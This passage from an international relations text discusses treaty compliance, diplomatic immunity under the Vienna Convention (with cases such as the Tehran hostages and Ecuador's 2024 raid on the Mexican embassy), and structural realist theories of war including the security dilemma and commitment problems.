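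Retaliation also works poorly for small countries. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to 21 million dollars a year. But a tariff in Antigua would raise prices for Antiguans while barely affecting American exporters.

The American lawyer Louis Henkin claimed in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that, despite these weaknesses, almost all states keep almost all their legal obligations almost all the time. The news reports breaches but not routine compliance, such as a Greek tanker passing through Danish waters without trouble. Later writers, among them the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, added that states comply with little enforcement. They thought most breaches come from vague treaties, governments that lack the means to comply, or unexpected social and economic changes. They therefore proposed clarifying the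 rules and helping governments follow them.

Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties, but doubt that this shows much about the power of law. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts their mistakes and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they may comply so often because most of the treaties they sign require only what they would have done anyway.

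A better measure, they argue, is a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, several famous treaties were shallow. The first agreement from the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s let both sides keep the long-range land missiles they had or were already building. The second would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

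They even doubt the depth of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because most of the cuts in emissions came before it was ratified. That doubt is less convincing for its later amendments, which required a complete phase-out. But the protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, so it is not evidence that deep treaties work without enforcement.

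Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries to explain why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Without an agreement, each country would charge a 100 per cent tariff. As the agreed cuts grow, the profit from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side can expect two periods of retaliation for cheating, but even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern fits the history of trade, where stronger enforcement accompanied deeper agreements.

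Some breaches are also plainly deliberate, and technical help would not have corrected them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Downs and colleagues cite a Japanese cruiser that was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

Arms control is also the hardest case for the argument made by Downs and colleagues. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of weapons, and they did so without any outside power to punish cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that such agreements may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that had built up these weapons was disappearing. That reply is weaker for a treaty signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. It also risks making their theory impossible to refute, since one can nearly always say afterwards that a government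 had changed its mind before it signed.

Henkin can be right that states usually comply with international law even if Downs and colleagues are right that they comply because it mostly requires little of them. Such shallow law still supports order. Two countries may both be content with a boundary at sea, but their fishermen need to know where it runs. But the high rate of compliance is weak evidence that governments would obey a law that required a large sacrifice.

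### Does a pretext constrain anyone?

Bull claims that even a dishonest pretext constrains a government, partly because a pretext must give some weight to other states' interests if it is to persuade them. An appeal to self-defence, for example, invokes a right that every other state wants for itself. That appeal may limit what the government does next, since self-defence is a weak justification for annexing a province.

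In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had guaranteed along with the other great powers. The German chancellor told parliament that the invasion was necessary but broke international law, and he promised to repair the wrong after the war. The attack helped to unite a British cabinet that had been divided over whether to fight, and it gave the government a cause that the public could support. Britain also feared German control of the Channel coast, so the broken treaty was only part of its reason for fighting.

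The United States gave legal reasons for two of its most disputed recent uses of force. After bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and the American ambassador told the Council that this was a law enforcement operation based on criminal charges in the United States. This argument is weak because one country's criminal charges do not entitle it to send troops into another. Russia condemned the raid as a breach of sovereignty. Putin had also given a legal reason for invading Ukraine in February 2022, describing the invasion as self-defence.

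Trump was less careful than his ambassador. That same week, he told *The New York Times* that he did not need international law and that only his own morality could stop him. When the reporters pressed him, he said his government did have to follow international law, but that this depended on how the term was defined.

These cases show that great powers still use the common language of law, at least at the United Nations, though they are poor evidence that this language restrains those powers. American troops left Caracas within hours, as one might expect if the operation was an arrest, but occupying a country of nearly thirty million people would have been costly whatever Washington called the operation.

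Trump's demand for Greenland, also in January 2026, is closer to a case without a pretext. He justified it mainly by American security needs, which gave Denmark no reason to agree and gave other allies cause to worry about their own territory. Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland. Trump then ruled out force and dropped the tariffs he had threatened. Bull would have expected such a claim to alarm other governments, although falling financial markets may also have influenced Trump.

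### War as an institution

Bull counted war among the institutions of international society. He called it "an inherently normative phenomenon", because people need rules to tell war apart from other killing. The rules determine who may fight, for what reasons and by what means, and whether others may stay neutral. A king's soldier and a pirate might both sink a merchant ship, but only the soldier could expect his captors to treat him as a prisoner of war.

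Bull thought war threatens the society of states and also helps to maintain it. A large war can destroy states along with the rules they shared. But states have no police force, so war may be their only way to stop a conqueror or enforce a basic right, and a balance of power depends on the threat of war. War has also sometimes brought changes that peaceful methods had not, such as the independence of Bangladesh in 1971.

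Using war to preserve the balance can conflict with the law. Suppose A, with its strength of 5, attacks nobody but grows through trade until it reaches 8. B and C, with 7 between them, can no longer stop it. To preserve the balance, they would have had to attack earlier, when A had done nothing wrong, and other states would have seen them as aggressors. The United Nations Charter forbids such a war, since it allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission.

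War also enforces rules very unevenly. The Security Council approved the war over Kuwait, but Russia could veto any resolution to use force in defence of Ukraine.

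## Why do states respect diplomats when nobody can force them to?

Diplomacy is the remaining institution on Bull's list, and governments follow its rules much more reliably than the rules on war. The local police could force their way into an embassy in a few minutes, and no world police would stop them, but they almost never do. Governments want embassies of their own abroad, and these are just as defenceless.

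### What diplomats do

Bull gave diplomacy five functions: communicating, negotiating, gathering information, reducing friction and symbolising the society of states. The first two often happen in the same meeting. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey some months after Soviet missiles left Cuba. Neither government could easily have made this bargain in public.

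Embassies also help governments avoid guessing at each other's intentions. A military attaché who watches a neighbour's annual exercise can report that the tanks near the border are not an invasion force.

Diplomats reduce friction partly through rules that look trivial. In 1661 the servants of the French and Spanish ambassadors fought in the streets of London over whose coach should go first, and several men died. The Congress of Vienna settled such disputes in 1815 by ranking ambassadors by date of arrival, so Malta's ambassador can walk in ahead of an American ambassador who arrived later. The ceremony also shows everyone present that governments that agree on little else accept some of the same rules.

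### The Vienna Convention

Ancient peoples who wanted to deal with one another without conquest, such as the Greek cities and the states of India, treated envoys as sacrosanct, at first for religious reasons, according to Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. The practice mattered less to Rome and Byzantium, which she describes as intent on subjugation. In Europe the central rules had been stable for over two hundred years when 81 states met in Vienna in 1961 to write them down. Almost every state has since joined the treaty.

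The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law) has 53 articles, but a few rules do most of the work:

- The host's officials may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. The host must also protect the building from everyone else.
- The host may not arrest or detain a diplomat.
- A diplomat is immune from criminal prosecution in the host country, and from most civil lawsuits.
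- Nobody may open or detain the diplomatic bag, which carries an embassy's official papers.
- The host may expel a diplomat "at any time and without having to explain its decision".

An embassy is still the host's territory, and diplomats have a duty to obey local law. Immunity means only that the host cannot enforce that law against them. Their own government can prosecute them at home or waive their immunity. In 1997 a Georgian diplomat in Washington drove drunk and killed a sixteen-year-old girl. Georgia waived his immunity, and an American court sent him to prison.

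The rules still apply in wartime, when the host must let enemy diplomats leave and protect their empty embassy. Governments followed a similar custom before the Convention. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States kept Japanese diplomats in comfortable hotels, and in 1942 it exchanged them for American diplomats from Tokyo.

### Why the rule mostly enforces itself

Denza attributes the Convention's success partly to reciprocity, since every state both sends and receives diplomats. A government might like to search the foreign embassies in its capital, but it would not want other governments to search its embassies abroad. Its diplomats abroad are, as she puts it, "in a sense hostages", who may suffer if it mistreats the diplomats it receives.

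The conference offers some evidence for this explanation, because agreement was harder where the roles of host and guest were less equal. Perhaps its most controversial subject was whether embassies could freely use radio transmitters, which in 1961 only technologically advanced states had. The other states would have hosted transmitters without having any of their own, and they worried that embassies would use them to broadcast propaganda. The delegates eventually agreed that an embassy needs the host's consent to install one.

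Most serious breaches are also easy to see. An ambassador knows at once if police have entered the embassy, whereas a government can hide warheads from an inspector. Secret breaches are more common than open ones. Denza notes that governments secretly interfered with diplomatic mail and denied it when caught. In the 1980s the Americans discovered that their new embassy in Moscow was full of listening devices. Soviet workers had helped to build it.

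A government can usually retaliate without much harm to itself, and it can match the retaliation to the offence. In March 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility and expelled 23 British diplomats. Neither government needed an army or a court, or had to raise prices for its own consumers, as Antigua would have done by taxing American goods.

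Expulsion also lets a host deal with a spy without breaking the rule that protects all diplomats. The host does not have to prove anything, which is useful because spying is hard to prove and hard to distinguish from the ordinary work of gathering information. If the spy's government refuses to recall him, the host can stop recognising him as a diplomat. He will then soon lose his immunity, so he has a strong reason to leave.

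Under the Convention, a government whose embassy has been raided may expel the offending government's diplomats, break off relations or apply a rule as narrowly as that government does, but it must still leave that government's embassy alone. Fear of an illegal reprisal may deter governments from raiding embassies anyway.

### The Tehran hostages

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack lasted about three hours, and no Iranian police or soldiers intervened. That February, Revolutionary Guards had rescued the ambassador from an earlier attack, and the prime minister had written to express his regret. This time Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, approved of the militants. He announced that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah, whom it had admitted the previous month.

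The International Court of Justice held in *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980) that Iran had broken the Convention by failing to protect the embassy. The Court did not find enough evidence that the militants were acting for Iran when they attacked, but it held that the occupation became Iran's own act, and a second breach, once Khomeini and other authorities decided to continue it.

Iran did not appear in court. Its foreign minister wrote that the hostages were a "marginal and secondary" part of a larger problem, which included 25 years of American interference and the CIA's alleged role in the 1953 coup. The Court replied that even if these charges were true, Iran could have expelled the diplomats or broken off relations. It described diplomatic law as a "self-contained régime", meaning that the law already provides remedies for its own abuse.

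All fifteen judges ordered Iran to release the hostages, including the two who voted against finding it responsible. Iran had rejected a similar order in December 1979, and it kept most of the hostages until January 1981, 444 days after the attack. An American attempt to rescue them by force in April 1980 also failed, and eight servicemen died. Denza thinks the judgment helped the United States keep international support and secure the hostages' release, which Algeria brokered. But the United States had also frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and Iraq had invaded Iran in September 1980, so it is hard to say how much the judgment contributed.

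The threat of losing its own embassy in Washington did little to restrain Iran. Its new rulers did not much value good relations with the United States, and the occupation of the American embassy helped Khomeini's supporters against more moderate politicians. The Americans could have seized the Iranian diplomats in Washington but expelled them instead.

Even so, Iran did not abandon the rule altogether. The Court found that Iranian authorities stopped attacks on other embassies, and that Khomeini told the militants who had occupied an Iraqi consulate to leave. Iran soon needed the rule's protection. Gunmen seized its London embassy on 30 April 1980, while Iran still held the Americans, and British soldiers later stormed the building and rescued nineteen hostages.

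### The shooting in London

On 17 April 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London fired at demonstrators outside and killed Yvonne Fletcher, a police officer. The police surrounded the building but did not go in. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone in the mission, probably including the killer, flew home ten days after the shooting.

The Court had called the host's remedies "entirely efficacious", but when Britain used them in London, a murderer left the country unpunished. Libya could have prosecuted him or waived his immunity, and it did neither. Britain still had good reasons for restraint, because Libyan forces had surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli and a raid in London might have led to the deaths of the people trapped there.

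Britain later decided not to seek changes to the Convention, though in 1987 Parliament gave ministers the power to withdraw a building's diplomatic status in some circumstances. In 2012 British officials warned Ecuador that they could use this law to arrest Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who had taken refuge in Ecuador's London embassy. Ecuador protested and Britain backed down. Police waited outside or nearby for almost seven years, until Ecuador stopped protecting him and invited them in.

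### Ecuador's raid on the Mexican embassy

Ecuador was less patient when it was the host state. On 5 April 2024 its police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice president convicted of corruption, to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Officers overpowered Roberto Canseco, the diplomat in charge, when he tried to stop them, according to La Razón's *Extienden casi un año litigio México-Ecuador* (2026).

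Ecuador accused Mexico of interfering in its affairs by sheltering a fugitive, as Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice* reports. The complaint may have some merit, but the Convention does not allow a raid even if an embassy abuses its position. Ecuador had already declared the Mexican ambassador unwelcome, but this did not help it arrest Glas, because expelling a diplomat does not remove someone hiding in the embassy. Breaking off relations would have closed the embassy, but its premises would still have been protected. The remedies that the Court praised in 1980 therefore work less well when an embassy shelters a refugee than when a diplomat spies.

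Mexico broke off relations and sued. In *Embassy of Mexico in Quito* (2024), the Court declined to order emergency measures. According to AméricaEconomía, Ecuador had repeatedly promised to respect international law, and the Court treated these promises as binding. Ecuador filed its own case against Mexico for sheltering Glas. Neither case will end soon. In Mexico's case, Ecuador has until 25 February 2027 to file its last written argument, according to Vanguardia's *Se alarga pleito México-Ecuador*, and hearings may follow.

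Other governments condemned the raid almost unanimously. In the Organization of American States, 29 members voted to condemn it and only Ecuador voted against. But Ecuador kept Glas in prison, and its president, Daniel Noboa, won re-election a year later. In July 2026 Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, was still demanding that Ecuador make amends before relations could resume, according to El Litoral's *México exigió a Ecuador admitir la "invasión" a su embajada en 2024* (2026). A government can evidently survive such a breach with moderate consequences, so fear of punishment is probably not the only reason other governments hold back.

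### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

Many recent attacks on diplomats came from crowds or unidentified attackers, and the victims' governments blamed the host state for failing to protect them. In January 2025 protesters in Kinshasa attacked several embassies, including those of Rwanda, France and Belgium. On 1 March 2026 a crowd angry about the killing of Iran's supreme leader tried to storm the American consulate in Karachi, and at least ten people died, according to Dawn's *Shooting at Karachi’s US consulate*. In April attackers stormed Kuwait's consulate in Basra, and Kuwait held the Iraqi government fully responsible, according to WAM's *Kuwait strongly condemns storming, sabotage against its consulate in Basra* (2026). A separate 1963 treaty gives consulates similar but somewhat weaker protections than embassies.

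Accusations against a host's own officials are more serious. The European Union said that Iranian security forces assaulted two French diplomats in Tehran on 19 July 2026 (WAM, *EU condemns attack on French diplomats in Tehran*, 2026). In October, China accused a Japanese officer of entering its embassy in Tokyo (Alzuhairi, *China calls Tokyo embassy intrusion serious breach of diplomatic protections*, 2026).

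Drones have created a different problem for the Convention, which makes the host responsible for protecting an embassy. In July 2026, the Russian state news outlet Vesti reported that Russia had demanded that Sweden obey the Convention after two drones attacked the Russian embassy in Stockholm. In November, Russian drone attacks on Kyiv damaged the Austrian embassy, and Austria summoned the Russian ambassador, according to Vindobona's *Austrian Embassy Damaged in Attack in Kyiv* (2026). Ukraine was the host, but it cannot stop every Russian drone.

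These reports show that governments, including some that have broken other important rules, still appeal to the rule when they are the victims. We cannot tell from the reports whether breaches are becoming more common, because they leave out the embassies where nothing happened.

### Parking tickets in New York

Parking tickets offer an easier way than embassy raids to study whether people obey rules without penalties. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared United Nations diplomats in Manhattan. Until 2002, immunity meant that none of them had to pay parking fines. Because they all parked under the same rules, differences in their behavior were likely to reflect the habits and attitudes they brought with them.

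Between November 1997 and late 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats averaged roughly 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Sweden, Canada, Japan and Colombia had none. In general, diplomats from countries that scored worse in surveys of corruption left significantly more tickets unpaid.

Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, also found more violations among officials from countries where people viewed the United States less favourably. A diplomat may find it easier to ignore a rule if he dislikes the people it protects.

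In 2002 New York City gained the right to take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with several unpaid parking tickets, and unpaid violations fell by about 98 per cent. Diplomats were still immune from prosecution, but they wanted to keep their plates.

Norms were enough to make some diplomats obey the rules, and a modest penalty changed the behaviour of most of the others. The evidence for norms is weaker, because countries with little corruption may also differ in other ways, such as whether their missions pay for garages. The sudden fall in violations after the rule changed is harder to explain without the penalty.

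The study is less informative about why governments leave embassies alone, because a government has a reason for restraint that an individual diplomat lacks. A diplomat who parks by a fire hydrant saves himself time while his country bears the embarrassment, but a government that orders a raid on an embassy puts its own embassies at risk. New York's experience also shows why hosts need small penalties. The United States was unlikely to expel a diplomat over a parking ticket, but it could credibly threaten to take his number plates.

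### What each side has to lose

Mutual exposure protects diplomats only if each government holds something that the other values. A 2017 dispute between Malaysia and North Korea illustrates this. After assassins killed the North Korean leader's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport, Malaysia expelled the North Korean ambassador. North Korea then barred Malaysians from leaving, including embassy staff and their families, although the Convention requires a host to let diplomats leave. Malaysia barred North Koreans from leaving in return. Within a month the last nine Malaysians flew home, and Malaysia released the body and let North Koreans wanted for questioning leave the country.

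Each side had people the other wanted back, so both had a reason to settle without violence. But the settlement rewarded North Korea for taking hostages. If Malaysia had held nobody that North Korea wanted, Malaysia's diplomats would have had to rely on North Korea's respect for the law.

A government must also be able to control its own officials and crowds, or it cannot protect embassies even if it wants to. It must expect to need the other side again, as cooperation through reciprocity generally requires. Rulers who expect to be isolated anyway, or who think they can conquer the other country, have less reason to protect its ambassador.

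Finally, a state usually gives up little by obeying the rule. A host that leaves an embassy alone may miss some secrets or fail to arrest a fugitive, but it rarely risks its survival. By the standard of Downs and his colleagues, the rule is usually fairly shallow for most governments. A government that reliably respects embassies might still refuse a disarmament treaty, for the reasons that defeated the American plan of 1946.

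## Why do structural realists deny that states form a society?

Structural realists can accept that states share rules, such as those that protect embassies, but they deny that shared rules explain much of the order among states. They think states form only a system, not a society as Bull held. Kenneth Waltz set out the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

### Waltz's argument

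Earlier realists had traced war partly to human nature. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, an article from 1988, Waltz notes that Hans Morgenthau named the desire for scarce goods as one of two roots of conflict. People who want the same things will struggle for power even if nobody's desires are evil. But Morgenthau kept drifting back to the other root, a lust for power in human beings. Waltz left human nature out of his own theory, which he called neorealism or structural realism without distinguishing the two. It has five steps:

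1. States have no central authority above them.
2. Whatever else they want, they want to survive.
3. Nobody guarantees their survival, so they must rely on self-help, meaning their own strength and any allies they can find.
4. States that do this badly suffer for it, and others imitate those that do it well.
5. States tend to balance against the strongest power by arming or forming alliances, even if none of them wants a balance.

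States have often imitated each other's armies. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, other governments copied the Prussian general staff. Japan, which had been modelling its army on France's, brought in a German adviser in 1885.

Waltz modeled his argument on economics. Every baker in a town would like to charge more for bread, but customers go to whoever charges less, so prices stay low. An economist can explain the price without knowing whether the bakers are greedy or kind. Waltz thought a theory of international politics could likewise ignore whether a state was a democracy or a monarchy. He expected the main differences between international systems under anarchy to come from the distribution of power, especially the number of great powers.

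Self-help also limits cooperation. A steel company can rely on buying bread, so it does not grow its own wheat. But a state that buys its steel from a rival may lose the supply in a war, so it may prefer to make steel at home even if that costs more. It may also turn down a profitable deal if the rival would gain more.

The balancing step in Waltz's argument is the most doubtful historically, since many of the ancient systems scholars have examined ended with one state dominating the others. His other steps could still hold in those cases, because a state can want to survive and still fail to.

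### What is left for rules to do

Some realists hold that shared rules reflect which states are powerful but have no influence on what states do. *Class on Hedley Bull* distinguishes this from Carr's view that power determines which rules states have, but that those rules do influence them.

Realists can interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in two ways. The treaty allows the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, and its other members promise not to acquire any. A realist who thinks rules reflect power without changing what states do would say that most of these members would have done without the weapons anyway. A realist who follows Carr could grant that the treaty stopped some of them, but add that it exists because the superpowers wanted few rivals and pressed their allies to sign.

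Carr's view is more plausible, since it doesn't imply that governments waste years negotiating rules that change nothing. But it is harder to test. Germany and Japan have long had the money and skill to build nuclear weapons, and in 1993 Waltz expected both to feel growing pressure to do so. Neither has done so. A realist can explain this by American protection, and a follower of Bull by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and public opposition to the weapons. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right, because American protection and public opinion have both discouraged building them.

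### The security dilemma

On Waltz's account, states can end up in danger even if none is aggressive. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When one state arms to be safe, others become less safe and arm too, so the first state may gain nothing. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem a year later and stressed a failure of imagination. Each government feels its own fear and knows it means no harm. It can't see why anyone should fear it, so it takes the other side's weapons as proof of hostility.

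The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea furthest, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He points out that a person can put bars on her windows without alarming her neighbors, but states have fewer ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also stop Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but he overlooked the threat that the British navy posed to Germany's trade and colonies.

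Jervis also quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, just as only burglars need to fear a law against burglary. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection would have counted as evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

A government can also mistake an aggressive state for a frightened one. Jervis thinks the British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Their concessions might have calmed Germany if it had been frightened, but instead they helped its aggression.

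### A stag hunt with weapons

Jervis explains the dilemma with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who would rather have the stag may still chase a rabbit because he fears that another hunter is about to do so.

Suppose two states must each choose between arming and restraint. The table gives the payoff to the state that is choosing.

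| | The other shows restraint | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome for both states, worth 4 to each. A state that arms gets 3 if the other shows restraint and 2 if the other arms too, while a state that shows restraint alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4*p* on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so a government that is 60 per cent sure of its neighbour's restraint will arm. If the neighbour is equally unsure, it will arm too, and each will see the other do what it feared.

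The result depends heavily on what happens to a state that disarms alone. If it would survive fairly well, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice whenever the other state was more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. If disarming alone would be a disaster, with a payoff of −4, that threshold would rise to about 86 per cent. Jervis thought life among states would be much nastier if states were as vulnerable as people, which is close to the argument Bull took from Spinoza.

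Vulnerability also differs from state to state. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait to see whether a disturbance on the Continent grew. Austria had strong powers on several sides and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states, a claim the British rejected. Jervis can explain this difference by Austria's smaller room for error, without supposing that the Austrians were more aggressive than the British.

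### Jervis's four worlds

Weapons also affect how bad the dilemma is. Jervis considers whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether governments can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Combining the answers gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous. States that only want safety arm like aggressors and may strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. States of similar strength can often all be secure. |
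| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Others get some warning. | Safest. States can defend themselves without alarming anyone. |

One way to judge the advantage is by cost. Suppose a state can offset 100 million spent on its neighbour's tanks with 50 million spent on mines and trenches. If the neighbour can offset that at the same ratio, it needs only 25 million more, and the arms race soon ends. If each side had to spend more than the other to stay safe, the race would speed up.

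Jervis thinks that in most periods defence has had the advantage, but offensive and defensive weapons have been hard to tell apart. Fortresses make attack difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also be used to invade.

But governments act on their beliefs about weapons, which can be wrong. Before 1914, European governments remembered Prussia's quick victories and expected the side that moved first to win, but trenches and machine guns inflicted terrible losses on attackers. According to Jervis, the European powers behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous of his four worlds, when they could have lived in the safest if they had understood their own technology.

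Nuclear weapons partly reverse the usual meaning of attack and defence. Missiles on submarines are useful for retaliation but not for finding the other side's submarines, so each side can build more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Equipment for hunting submarines is more threatening, because it might let a country attack without fear of retaliation. But navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant ships, so governments can't always tell whether this equipment is meant for defence or attack.

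John Mearsheimer, an American realist, objects that explaining wars by the advantage of attack is nearly circular. If historians call attack dominant whenever an invasion succeeds, they can't use its dominance to explain the success. Jervis's comparison of costs avoids this problem because someone could in principle make it before a war, though the generals of 1914 had years to make it and got it badly wrong.

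### How much power is enough?

Waltz believed that states want enough power to be secure and that seeking much more is usually a mistake. Scholars call this view defensive realism. A state that conquers its neighbours alarms other states, which may unite against it. The conqueror must also pay for garrisons and may face an angry population for decades.

Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is the main statement of offensive realism. He starts from nearly the same premises as Waltz. Great powers live under anarchy and want to survive, they can hurt one another, and none can be certain what the others intend. But he concludes that they should seek as much power as they can. A government doesn't know who will rule its neighbours in twenty years, or how strong those neighbours will be, so it is safest if it dominates its region. He thinks oceans make it nearly impossible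 to dominate the whole world, and that the United States is the only modern great power to have dominated its region.

Much of this dispute is about whether states gain from conquest. Mearsheimer cites a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments tend to start wars they expect to win, and the winner can lose more than it gains. Germany tried to dominate Europe twice and ended up smaller and divided. Mearsheimer replies that it came close both times, so the attempts were not obviously irrational.

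Defensive realists tend to blame such attempts on mistaken beliefs or on domestic groups that profit from expansion. That may be true, but it places part of the explanation inside the state, and Waltz had hoped his theory would not need to rely on causes there.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Neither version of realism quite explains why states fight when they could bargain. War destroys lives and money, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Anarchy means nobody will stop them from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they fail to settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main answers that don't assume leaders are irrational. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which they can find a good bargain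 but can't trust each other to keep it.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a province that will yield 100 million a year for ten years. If they fight now, the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole province, and the war costs each side 50 million. The declining state can expect 650 million from fighting (70 per cent of 1,000 million, minus 50 million), and the rising state can expect 250 million. If they instead split the revenue, with 700 million going to the declining state and 300 million to the rising state, each would be 50 million better off.

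By next year, though, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 30 per cent. The rising state could then expect 580 million from a war over the remaining nine years' revenue, and it would not settle for less. That leaves at most 320 million for the declining state. Even if it keeps all of the first year's revenue, it gets no more than 420 million in total, so it does better by fighting now.

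The rising state would promise to respect the 700 to 300 split, but once it is stronger it will have a reason to demand more, and no court can hold it to its word. Even if the declining state does not expect an attack, it may fear the terms it will have to accept later. German leaders had a similar worry in 1914, and a promise from the Tsar would not have reassured them, because they expected Russia's new railways and larger army to leave Germany much weaker by about 1917.

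Powell (2006) worries that "commitment problem" could become a label for anything that goes wrong under anarchy. The idea would explain very little if different wars had nothing in common except that the states could not bind themselves. He argues that Fearon's cases share a more specific mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In the example, if the declining state's chances fell only from 70 to 68 per cent, the first year's revenue would make waiting worthwhile, because the state could then count on at least 662 million, more than it expects from war. Slow decline therefore leaves room for bargains under the same anarchy.

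### Can something constant explain war and peace?

Sweden and Denmark fought each other repeatedly for centuries but have not done so since 1814. They lived under anarchy throughout, so anarchy alone can't explain the change.

Waltz accepted much of this objection. He claimed to explain why war keeps recurring, not why a particular war breaks out. Similarly, the lack of a fire brigade helps explain why a town keeps losing houses to fire, but not why a particular house caught fire. Waltz's theory also included a factor that varies, the number of great powers. He thought two were safer than several, because each could concentrate on the other and depended less on unreliable allies. The Cold War fits this claim, though nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time. Peace between Sweden and Denmark fits less well, because it lasted while the number of great powers changed several times. Wendt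 would look instead at how the two countries came to see each other.

Long historical changes cause a similar difficulty. Waltz builds his theory on how authority is organised, with no unit entitled to command the others. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a 1983 review of Waltz's book, the American political scientist John Ruggie objects that this misses the change from medieval to modern Europe. A medieval village might owe duties to a lord, a bishop and a distant king, whose powers overlapped. Sovereign states later claimed exclusive authority over their territory. Both arrangements lacked a common ruler, so Waltz's account of anarchy cannot distinguish them.

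Another political scientist, Markus Fischer, defended the realists in 1992 by arguing that medieval lords seized land and formed alliances much as states do, despite their talk of Christian unity. If he is right, the change from medieval lordship to modern states affected war less than Ruggie thought, though it still greatly affected who could tax a village.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz grants that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed. But he counts new weapons, more trade and more democracies as changes within the system, and thinks only the end of anarchy would make his theory obsolete. He expected other states to balance against the United States eventually, but said he could not use the theory to predict when. This makes the prediction hard to refute, since a realist can always say that the balancing will come later.

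### Is anarchy the defining feature at all?

Helen Milner, an American political scientist, argued in 1991 that theorists exaggerate the difference between domestic and international politics. Some governments barely control their own territory, and some states accept outside authority, as European Union members do when they obey the EU's court. She thought interdependence, where each state's success depends on what the others do, deserved at least as much attention as anarchy.

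Waltz had already conceded that governments do not always bring peace, noting that the most destructive wars in the century after Napoleon took place within states. One of them, the Taiping Rebellion in China, may have killed twenty million people. For Waltz, domestic and international politics differ in who is responsible for protection. A shopkeeper in Lyon can call the police, but France has no similar authority to protect it. His answer works well for countries with effective police and less well for the failing governments that Milner had in mind.

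Jack Donnelly, another American theorist, doubted in 2015 that anarchy has any general effects. He found that the concept had been much less prominent in the field before Waltz's book. He had also pointed out that small bands of foragers have no ruler, yet they typically share food and do not form the balances of power that Waltz expects among states. A realist can reasonably answer that foragers rely on their companions for survival, while states have to look after themselves. But a realist who says this concedes Donnelly's main point, because anarchy then leads to balancing only when the parties are also armed, separate and afraid of one another.

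Bull objected that realists mistake one element of world politics, the struggle for power, for the whole. He thought cooperation between states and people's loyalties and quarrels across borders also matter. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of missiles at each other while working together to eradicate smallpox.

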